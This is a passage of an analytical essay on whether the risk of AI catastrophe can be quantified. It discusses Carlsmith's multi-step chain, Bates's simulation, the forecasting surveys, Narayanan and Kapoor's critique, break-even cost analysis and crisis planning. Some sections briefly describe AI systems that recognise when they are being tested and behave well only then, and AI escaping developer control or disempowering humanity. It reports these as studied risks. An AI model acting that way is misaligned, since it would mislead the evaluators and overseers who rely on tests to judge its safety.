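The last two rows don't have to match for the superforecasters, because the median answer to each step can come from a different person. That can't explain the gap between Kokotajlo's 44 and 65 percent, which both come from his own answers. He was among the reviewers who worried that multiplying many steps makes the total too low.

### Three steps that may or may not be related

Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. These probabilities may be independent of each other, or they may all be high or all low together.

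| Steps at 0.9 | Probability of catastrophe | Chance of this case if independent | Chance if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 72.9% | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Two | 8.1% | 3/8 | 0 |
| One | 0.9% | 3/8 | 0 |
| None | 0.1% | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Mean** | | **12.5%** | **36.5%** |

If the steps are independent, half the cases have a risk of 0.9 percent or less, but the mean risk is 12.5 percent. A decision based on expected value uses the mean. If a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 10, it breaks even at a probability of 10 percent. Out of 1,000 such situations, about 125 would end in catastrophe without the measure. Buying it every time would cost 1,000 units and prevent losses of about 1,250, even though most of the purchases would turn out to be unnecessary.

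The other cases matter if someone can find out which case applies before paying. They would then buy the measure only when the risk is 72.9 percent, and their expected cost would fall from 1 unit to about 0.46.

The mean rises to 36.5 percent when the probabilities of the three steps rise and fall together, although each still averages 50 percent. Someone who answers "50 percent" three times gets 12.5 percent, which is wrong in this case, because if the first step happens, that is evidence that all three probabilities are high. The correct conditional answers would be 50, 82 and 89 percent, which multiply to 36.5 percent. The blogger titotal gives a real example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming even odds at each of six stages. Trump won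 it, and according to titotal, Silver later accepted that the estimate had been far too low. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, and should have better than even odds at the sixth.

The probabilities of the steps might rise and fall together because of a shared cause. If nobody can tell what goals an AI system has, it will be harder to make safe, and its faults will be harder to notice before release and to correct afterwards. But the probabilities could also move in opposite directions, since an alarming failure at one step might make everyone more careful at the others. If exactly one or two of the three probabilities are always high, the mean falls to 4.5 percent. Choosing between 4.5, 12.5 and 36.5 percent requires a theory of how the steps are connected, not more precise estimates of each step's average, so this is model uncertainty.

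### Bates's simulation

The health economist Alex Bates applied this kind of reasoning to Carlsmith's model in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest on AI forecasts. Bates surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, and 14 of the respondents considered themselves at least marginally expert. They answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that someone would invent advanced AI, and they set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 percent probability of catastrophe, not far from the 23.2 percent that respondents gave when asked directly.

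Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked a respondent's answer at random for every question and multiplied the six answers, which could come from six different people. A single low answer makes the product low, because none of the other answers can exceed 1. Just over half of the results were below 3 percent, while about one in twenty was 50 percent or more. Bates summarised all 5,000 with the geometric mean of odds, which came to 1.6 percent.

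The ordinary mean of the same results was about 9.7 percent. Multiplying the ordinary means for the six questions also gives about 9.7 percent, as it should when the steps are independent, so the simulation did not lower the expected risk. The 18.7 percent came from applying the geometric mean of odds to each question, and the 1.6 percent came from applying it to the final results.

Readers of the essay objected to that last step. The geometric mean can be sensible for pooling experts' estimates of the same thing, but Bates was describing possible worlds, and anyone betting on which world will turn up needs the arithmetic mean. In the three-step example with independent steps, the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 3.2 percent. An agency that used it would reject the measure that breaks even at 10 percent, and would lose on average by doing so. Bates replied that either average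 was defensible and that the spread of results mattered more. The spread does matter, but the objection is right for decisions based on expected value.

The survey also had a dependence problem. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together instead of mixing answers from different respondents, the mean rose from about 10 to about 17 percent, because respondents who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others. Mixing the answers assumes that being right about one step is independent of being right about the next, while keeping them together assumes that one respondent is right about every step. Neither seems likely, but pessimism about several steps probably reflects a general view of AI, which is a reason to lean towards the higher figure.

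The 1.6 percent estimate also depended heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, it rose to about 7 percent.

Bates drew the useful conclusion that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. One of the best questions to investigate was whether a misbehaving system would go on to disempower humanity. The self-described experts put the probability at 76 percent on average, and respondents as a whole put it at 57 percent. But single-number survey answers are a poor guide to how much anyone could learn. If every respondent had answered 50 percent because they thought AI safety would turn out to be either trivial or hopeless, the simulation would have treated 50 percent as a settled figure and missed both possibilities.

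### Other criticisms of the chain

Multiplying the steps gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledged that there are others. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases, but left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended. That omission can be large. One reviewer, Eli Lifland, gave 30 percent for Carlsmith's route and 35 to 40 percent for any existential catastrophe involving AI. On average, Bates's respondents gave a more than one-in-three chance that someone would deliberately direct advanced AI towards catastrophic actions if the earlier steps occurred. Bates's 1.6 percent excludes all those cases, though many of the attempts might fail.

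Lifland and another reviewer, Nate Soares, also objected to the direction of the argument. Carlsmith lists six things that must all happen for there to be a catastrophe, but one could instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. People are often reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so suppose they answer 80 percent to every question on both lists. The first list then gives a 26 percent chance of catastrophe, and the second gives 74 percent.

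Carlsmith anticipated part of this. He warned that people may fail to update on earlier steps and that adding steps can artificially lower the total, but also that using fewer steps can raise it by hiding how many things must happen. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is weak support, since he chose the numbers to be consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. His better reply is that some events do have several requirements. He said he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false.

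Another weakness of Bates's analysis is that it treats one framework as if it covered the field. Bates searched two online forums for models that gave a probability to each step and found eleven, but these were Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it, so they all used the same structure. Running 5,000 simulations of that structure explores parameter uncertainty thoroughly but hardly explores model uncertainty. As a check, Bates merged some of the steps, which made very low results less common but barely changed the geometric mean. Catastrophe still required every remaining step in the merged version. Bates said that a proper study of different structures would need another essay.

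### Why the totals differ so much

titotal gives eight reasons why estimates of existential risk spread over many orders of magnitude, and multi-step reasoning is only one of them. Multiplying does make errors grow. Suppose each of six steps is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5, and if they all go the same way, by a factor of 64.

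Another reason is that every such estimate contains some invented numbers, and the available data seldom cover the events that matter. titotal gives the example of a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to human extinction gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorism will cause it in the next 50 years. But if the plotted line curved down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and the systems people fear most do not exist yet.

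Guesses about very small probabilities also lack obvious bounds. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is below a billion, but nothing similar stops a guess about the probability of extinction from being a million times too high or too low. People often make such errors worse by anchoring on numbers they have just seen, which is titotal's explanation for the huge effect of question format in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys. They may also avoid small numbers out of modesty. A person who knows nothing about volcanoes might give a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

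The remaining reasons are other biases (such as remembering films about killer robots) and groupthink. Unlike the rest, groupthink can make estimates agree. If a respected person estimates 5 percent early on, others may settle near that figure, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Carlsmith had a related worry about his own estimate, because most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues already concerned about it.

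### What tests of present systems add

The systems in Carlsmith's first step were hypothetical when he wrote, and parts of his argument are now out of date. Companies had reasons to build AI that carries out plans, and they have since built it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the dangers from AI agents already at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Researchers can also now test some of the claims behind the chain. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which recast Carlsmith's premises, included the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system that knows this could behave well only when it expects to be tested.

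Developers have begun to publish their own step-by-step arguments, about particular models instead of the world in 2070. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight main claims to assess the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend. It grades many of these claims in words such as "unlikely", so Cooke's complaint about verbal confidence applies, and readers can't multiply the grades into an overall probability.

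Dependence also matters in Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. The company gives four reasons, two of which make this "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely". The stronger conclusion follows only if the reasons are at least partly independent. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which might weaken several of the reasons at once.

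METR staff examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing.

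If the models are thought safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reassurance may not last as they improve. This could matter soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating AI research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also judged that Anthropic had understated how much its progress was accelerating.

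This kind of evidence bears most directly on Carlsmith's first step and, less firmly, on his third. It does little to settle his disagreement with the superforecasters, which is mostly about later steps. Even if the first two steps were certain and the other estimates were unchanged, Carlsmith's total would rise to about 10 percent and the product of the superforecasters' medians to about 0.3 percent. Tests of a current model cannot show whether governments would regain control after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage.

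## Arguments over whether AI catastrophe can be quantified

Every published probability of AI catastrophe rests partly on judgment, because no test of today's systems can show how people would cope with much more powerful ones. Some writers conclude that nobody can quantify the risk, while others use the published figures much like any other risk estimate. Part of the dispute is about what "quantify" means.

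### Stating, testing and agreeing on a number

In the least demanding sense, a risk can be quantified if someone can state a number for it. Almost any belief meets this standard, since Ramsey's method needs only a bet to put a number on a belief, and thousands of people have stated numbers for AI catastrophe. A stricter sense requires that people can test the number, either against repeated events or against the record of whoever gave it. For a government, it matters most whether people can agree on the number well enough to base a decision on it.

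A probability estimate that nobody can test may still be good enough for a decision. For example, the two officials who put the probability of the severe flood scenario at 20 and 50 percent could both support the extendable wall without settling whose estimate was right.

Even stating a number requires a defined event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone giving a probability must specify the event, the period, how people are using AI, and the evidence and assumptions. It also separates a catastrophe from a permanent loss of humanity's future. People might recover from a catastrophe, and they might permanently lose control of their future through gradual institutional change without one. If C is the catastrophe and E the permanent loss, then

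P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C).

Two people who both say the probability of AI catastrophe is "5 percent" may be estimating different things. They may also have used different methods, since no standard method exists, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on these estimates. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a bare probability does not provide one. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts privately. They see three ways to justify a probability: from past cases, from a theory, or from the forecaster's own judgment.

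Car insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from past cases. Choosing a different group of drivers for comparison might change the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. People have tried to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or to lose control of it.

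They are right that the event as a whole lacks a good precedent, although parts of it have better ones, such as how quickly governments respond to industrial accidents. But they also rely on precedent themselves when, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to resemble earlier technologies in how organisations adopt and control it. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that they move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. Doubts about using the past to predict an AI catastrophe also apply to using it to predict that AI will be safe.

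Theory can help estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics, indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI by assuming it is about the same as a brain's, but that does not address whether people would lose control. Carlsmith's six steps do not provide such a theory either, because every input is a judgment. Still, asteroids set a very high standard. The EPA regulated dioxin for years without knowing the shape of its dose-response curve at low doses.

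The remaining basis for an estimate is people's judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation, for example that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They concluded that the forecasters had no special knowledge that made their hunches better than anyone else's.

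### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that past accuracy can justify trusting forecasters who cannot explain their estimates. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, while G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing that F is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

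Those figures assume that F and G forecast different events, in which case most of the forecasts are needed to average out luck. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1 percent. There is also a simpler check for exaggeration. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecaster is probably exaggerating, because that result would have only a 5 percent chance if the forecasts were right.

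So exaggeration is detectable in principle. In practice the objection still has force, because few of the questions people can score resemble AI extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is powerful are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that a popular scoring rule sets no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of their range. That conclusion is too strong, because under such a rule a forecaster who thinks 0.1 and 10 percent are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by answering with the mean, 5.05 percent, which is also the right figure for calculating expected loss.

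Forecasters can also have an incentive to understate the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) quotes a warning that forecasters on the website Metaculus can safely predict survival, because if they are wrong, nobody will be left to deduct their points. Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases.

### Acting without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that numbers make reasoning easier to check. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control within five years, and that such an escape would raise their probability of catastrophe to 5 percent. Their current probability of catastrophe must then be at least 0.5 percent. If they also say the risk is one in a million, a critic can point out the contradiction, which the word "negligible" would have hidden. Numbers also let others see when someone has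 changed their mind, and by how much.

These are good reasons to ask experts for numbers, but they do not show that the numbers are accurate enough to justify a law, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Some of the argument between the sides comes from treating the claim that estimates are worth collecting as incompatible with the claim that they are too inaccurate to justify a law, when both can be true.

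A reply that is harder to answer is that governments act on some view of the risk whether or not they state one, as British officials did when they kept vaccinating children during the BSE scare. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, and say restrictions are likely to increase the risk. A reader who commented on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

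They answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof, because a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle concerns who must justify their position, and following it would not make the risk any smaller. It is also disputable, because people endangered by a new technology could reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Congress, for example, told the EPA to protect health with an adequate margin of safety before the science was settled.

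However, a government that rejects a measure does not reveal how likely it thinks catastrophe is. It may think the measure would not work, or that it has no right to impose it.

### Which kind of uncertainty is it?

AI catastrophe is not mainly a matter of variability, because there is no population of catastrophes to measure. Smaller AI accidents vary and will leave records, but extrapolating from those records to extinction would be as unreliable as it is for terrorist attacks.

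Specialists don't agree on a model of AI catastrophe, so their uncertainty goes beyond parameter uncertainty, in which only the numbers in an agreed model are uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a technical workshop, says that people contest both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the values of key parameters, and that analysts have few methods for assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

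The disagreement about models may stem from broader disagreements that are not specific to AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine whether human-level AI would transform society at all, a question that comes before whether it would do harm. They trace much of the dispute to beliefs about history, such as whether technological progress keeps accelerating and how far ahead anyone can predict it. Technical expertise alone does not settle such questions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of extinction, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed".

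People agree more about values, at least in that almost everyone thinks extinction would be terrible. They disagree about how much present freedom or prosperity to give up to avoid it, how much future generations count, and whether a future run by AI could be good. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed widely on the last question.

Research could settle some of the factual questions, but perhaps not in time. Answering even the best near-term questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration would only slightly narrow the gap between sceptics and concerned participants.

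There is therefore a strong case for calling the uncertainty deep. Lempert's definition requires disagreement about models, probabilities or values, and people disagree about all three here. Months of paid discussion did not resolve these disagreements, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect the differences in worldview to remain.

The opposing argument is that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ordinary model uncertainty with high stakes. Whether a training method produces AI that seeks power is a causal question that researchers can test with experiments. One person can weight each model and calculate a probability, as in Bayesian averaging. The time researchers have depends partly on human choices, since a government could give them longer by slowing development. Calling uncertainty deep can also become an excuse for not doing the work, a complaint Cooke makes in the context of climate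 change.

A mixed answer fits the evidence better, because the parts of the problem differ.

| Question | Main kind of uncertainty | Could research settle it before decisions are due? |
|---|---|---|
| What can present systems do, and how often do they misbehave? | Parameter uncertainty, with variability between systems and uses | Often |
| How fast will abilities grow? | Parameter and model uncertainty | Partly |
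| Will much more capable systems seek power despite training? | Model uncertainty, and deep for decisions due soon | Perhaps not |
| Could people regain control afterwards? | Deep uncertainty | Probably not |
| How much should people give up to lower the risk? | Deep uncertainty about values | No |

An overall probability is no more certain than its least certain step. For Carlsmith's fifth step, the permanent loss of power, the superforecasters' median was 5 percent and Kokotajlo's answer was 95 percent. Even if everyone agreed about the other steps, the total would still vary by a factor of 19. Better tests of present systems would still help a company decide whether to release a model this month, because that decision does not depend on the whole chain in the same way.

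### Break-even probabilities

A government may not need an agreed probability if it knows how high the probability would have to be. Suppose a measure costs *c* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a loss *L*. If the probability of the loss without the measure is *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of *rpL*. It is worth its cost if *rpL* is more than *c*, so the break-even probability is

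p* = c/(rL).

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and each of three measures would halve its probability. The measures cost 0.05, 1 and 20, so they break even if the probability without them is 0.1, 2 and 40 percent, respectively. The table shows which measures would be worthwhile under some earlier estimates. The comparison is only illustrative because the estimates cover different events and periods.

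| Estimate | Cost 0.05 (0.1%) | Cost 1 (2%) | Cost 20 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 collaboration: 0.12% | Yes | No | No |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament: 0.38% | Yes | No | No |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament: 3% | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey median: 5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concerned participants, 2023 collaboration: 20% | Yes | Yes | No |

The median answers all support the same decision about the cheapest measure, and they also agree about the most expensive one, even though the highest median is more than 160 times the lowest. They support different decisions about the measure that costs 1. Some individuals with extreme estimates would still disagree with the medians. Someone who thinks the risk is practically zero would refuse even the cheapest measure, and someone who puts it at 99 percent would pay for the most expensive.

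Much of the difficulty in using the formula lies in estimating *r*, the share of the risk that the measure removes. If the measure that costs 1 removes only 1 percent of the risk instead of half, it breaks even at a 100 percent probability of catastrophe, so no probability could make it worth more than it costs. Estimates of *r* may also depend on estimates of *p*. Someone who expects catastrophe because they think AI is uncontrollable may also think that most safety measures are useless. This might help explain why, as Growiec and Prettner point out, the heads of some leading AI companies have given probabilities of roughly 10 to 25 percent and gone on building AI. A company that expects its rivals to continue may think that stopping alone would remove little of the risk, though it also has commercial reasons to continue.

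The formula also assumes that the measure does no other harm. Suppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies costs 1 and halves the risk of catastrophe, but adds a 1 percent chance that one of them uses its position to do equally severe damage. The expected cost is then 2, and the break-even probability doubles to 4 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such limits partly because the added risk could be larger than the risk removed, in which case no value of *p* would justify the limits.

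Another reader of their 2024 essay objected that *p* has no natural baseline for AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. But people create the risk from AI, and companies work on making AI controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. An expert who says 5 percent has usually assumed some amount of future safety work, often without saying how much. If that work includes the measure under discussion, using 5 percent as *p* would understate the measure's value.

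Finally, someone has to choose a value for *L*. If the loss is infinite because extinction would prevent every future life, the break-even probability of any measure with a finite cost is zero, and a government would have to fund anything that might help. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. For smaller catastrophes, *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that analysts have to estimate the size and structure of the harm as well as how it might begin.

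### How much to spend

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost–benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, so the case for spending does not depend on infinite losses. They think giving enormous weight to future generations would justify too much, because it would support reducing the risk even when that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and democratic governments cannot adopt such a policy.

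In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimates how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk. The paper starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. For comparison, the country gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, whose death rate was about 0.3 percent.

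In the model, people live through a period of danger, normally ten years, and then face a single risk of extinction. Spending an amount *x* lowers that risk to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share that money can remove and α is how effective the money is. The exponential term means that each additional dollar does less than the one before. In the main case, the starting risk is 1 percent, money can remove half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. These figures give no value to future generations.

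Since nobody knows the right values for the inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen ones, including a starting risk from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent in about two-thirds. When the starting risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

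A government has to choose one budget without knowing which simulation is closest to the truth. The best choice under that uncertainty can differ from 8.1 percent, which is the average of the best budgets in each simulation. The distributions are also assumptions. There are no data on what share of the risk spending a year's output would remove, and Jones allowed anything from none of the removable part to 99 percent of it.

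With the other inputs at their main values, the model's break-even point is a ten-year risk of about 0.24 percent, below which spending nothing is best. At 0.5 percent, optimal spending is already 8.3 percent of output. This steep rise lies in the range where experts disagree. If the risk were spread evenly up to 2100, the AI experts' 3 percent in the 2022 tournament would mean about 0.4 percent per decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would mean about 0.05 percent. Under the model, the experts' estimate would justify a very large programme and the superforecasters' estimate would justify none. The model's case for large spending therefore depends on inputs that are still in dispute.

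In an earlier model, Jones examined how much risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth from AI. *'The AI Dilemma'*, another writer's extension of that model, adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety and allows for economic growth that does not come from AI. If the economy can grow without AI, the case for accepting high risks from AI is weaker.

### Planning without probabilities

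Governments can also prepare for crises without ranking them by likelihood. From 2008 to 2020, pandemic influenza topped the UK government's register of national risks. The preparations for it did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years.

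Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tell this story to argue that planning should start from what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises. They chose four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each type they aimed for eight scenarios, one for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then rated capabilities, such as shutting down a deployed model, by whether each would be usable, necessary and effective in each scenario, and by how much harm using it would do to others.

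A government can apply several decision rules to the same ratings. It might look for capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or for those that matter only in the worst scenarios. In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. A rule that counted only decisive capabilities would instead rank containing a deployed system, which was decisive in 32 percent of scenarios, above mobilising institutions, which was decisive in 4 percent.

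These rankings are very provisional. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, no more than twice each, and did the rating themselves. Counting scenarios also gives each one equal weight, and where several fitted the same combination, the researchers chose the more severe. Likelihood therefore still affects the rankings through the choice of scenarios, as in RAND's water study, though the method makes that choice easier to inspect. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a gap in any one could make the response fail.

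Adaptive plans are another option, and AI companies already use a form of them. In their safety policies, they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and specify the safeguards that will follow when a model crosses one. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) objects that each company's triggers mainly cover its own decisions and focus on prevention. He proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for specified crises, which they could do even if they disagreed about how likely those crises were.

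Triggers depend on people agreeing about when they have been reached. Mengesha cites experiments, modeled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the threshold was, even though they wanted to avoid the disaster. It can also be hard to tell whether an AI threshold has been reached, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's July models.

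A more ambitious approach is exploratory modelling, which would run AI policies through thousands of simulated futures, as RAND did with the water plan. This would help identify combinations of conditions in which a policy fails. But RAND had an accepted model of how rain reaches aquifers, and there is no accepted model of how a licensing law would affect the behaviour of a superintelligent system. Analysts could use several rival models, but people would still dispute which to include.

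### When haste and delay are both dangerous

A robust policy has to do tolerably well whether AI turns out to be dangerous or safe. *AI as Normal Technology* explains why this is difficult. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations might help contain a superintelligent system, but it would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Making AI widely available would give more people the means of defence, but it might release a system that no one could control.

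Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit and recover from harm. Many of the policies they propose for this are "no regret" policies, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which they think would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They admit that others, such as encouraging companies to release their models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

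In 2026 they restated the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They allowed that limiting access to advanced AI might help for a short time, but said others would catch up within a few months at most. They would rather put that effort into defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the beliefs behind this advice, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people could control it without first making its goals safe. If those beliefs are wrong, resilience measures like DNA screening may come too late.

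Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend something similar for a different reason. They think governments that regulate too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait for clear evidence may run out of time to build the institutions they need. They therefore want governments to build the capacity to regulate now, through reporting requirements, testing and expert staff, and decide later how to use it. They say this would cost taxpayers money but burden AI companies very little.

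The table uses invented numbers to illustrate what such a policy depends on. It gives the cost of three policies in three futures, with the regret in brackets. "Prepare" means building the capacity to restrict AI but using that capacity only after a clear warning.

| Policy | AI is safe | Dangerous, with a warning | Dangerous, no warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press ahead | 0 (0) | 100 (85) | 100 (80) | 85 |
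| Restrict now | 30 (30) | 20 (5) | 20 (0) | 30 |
| Prepare | 1 (1) | 15 (0) | 90 (70) | 70 |

If danger always comes with a usable warning, preparing is by far the most robust policy, with a regret of at most 1. If danger may come without one, preparing has a maximum regret of 70, and restricting now is the best choice under the minimax regret rule. But if delay is also disastrous, perhaps because it leaves a hostile government ahead or postpones cures for many diseases, the loss from restricting safe AI might be 100 instead of 30. Preparing would then have the smallest maximum regret again, but that regret would still be 70, which is too large for the policy to count as robust.

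*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an AI researcher's essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives most weight to the possibility that there will be no usable warning. It argues that countries should agree to ban the development of more powerful AI because resilience is useless after extinction. That conclusion follows if extinction is more likely than not, as the researcher thinks it could be, but a ban would be hard to justify for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely.

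Suppose, in the same table, that restricting safe AI costs 30 and danger never comes with a warning. Restricting now then has a lower expected cost than preparing only if the probability of danger is above about 29 percent. Either way, measures that make a warning more likely are quite valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Winter and Bullock, want governments to require more transparency from AI developers and to protect employees who report dangers.
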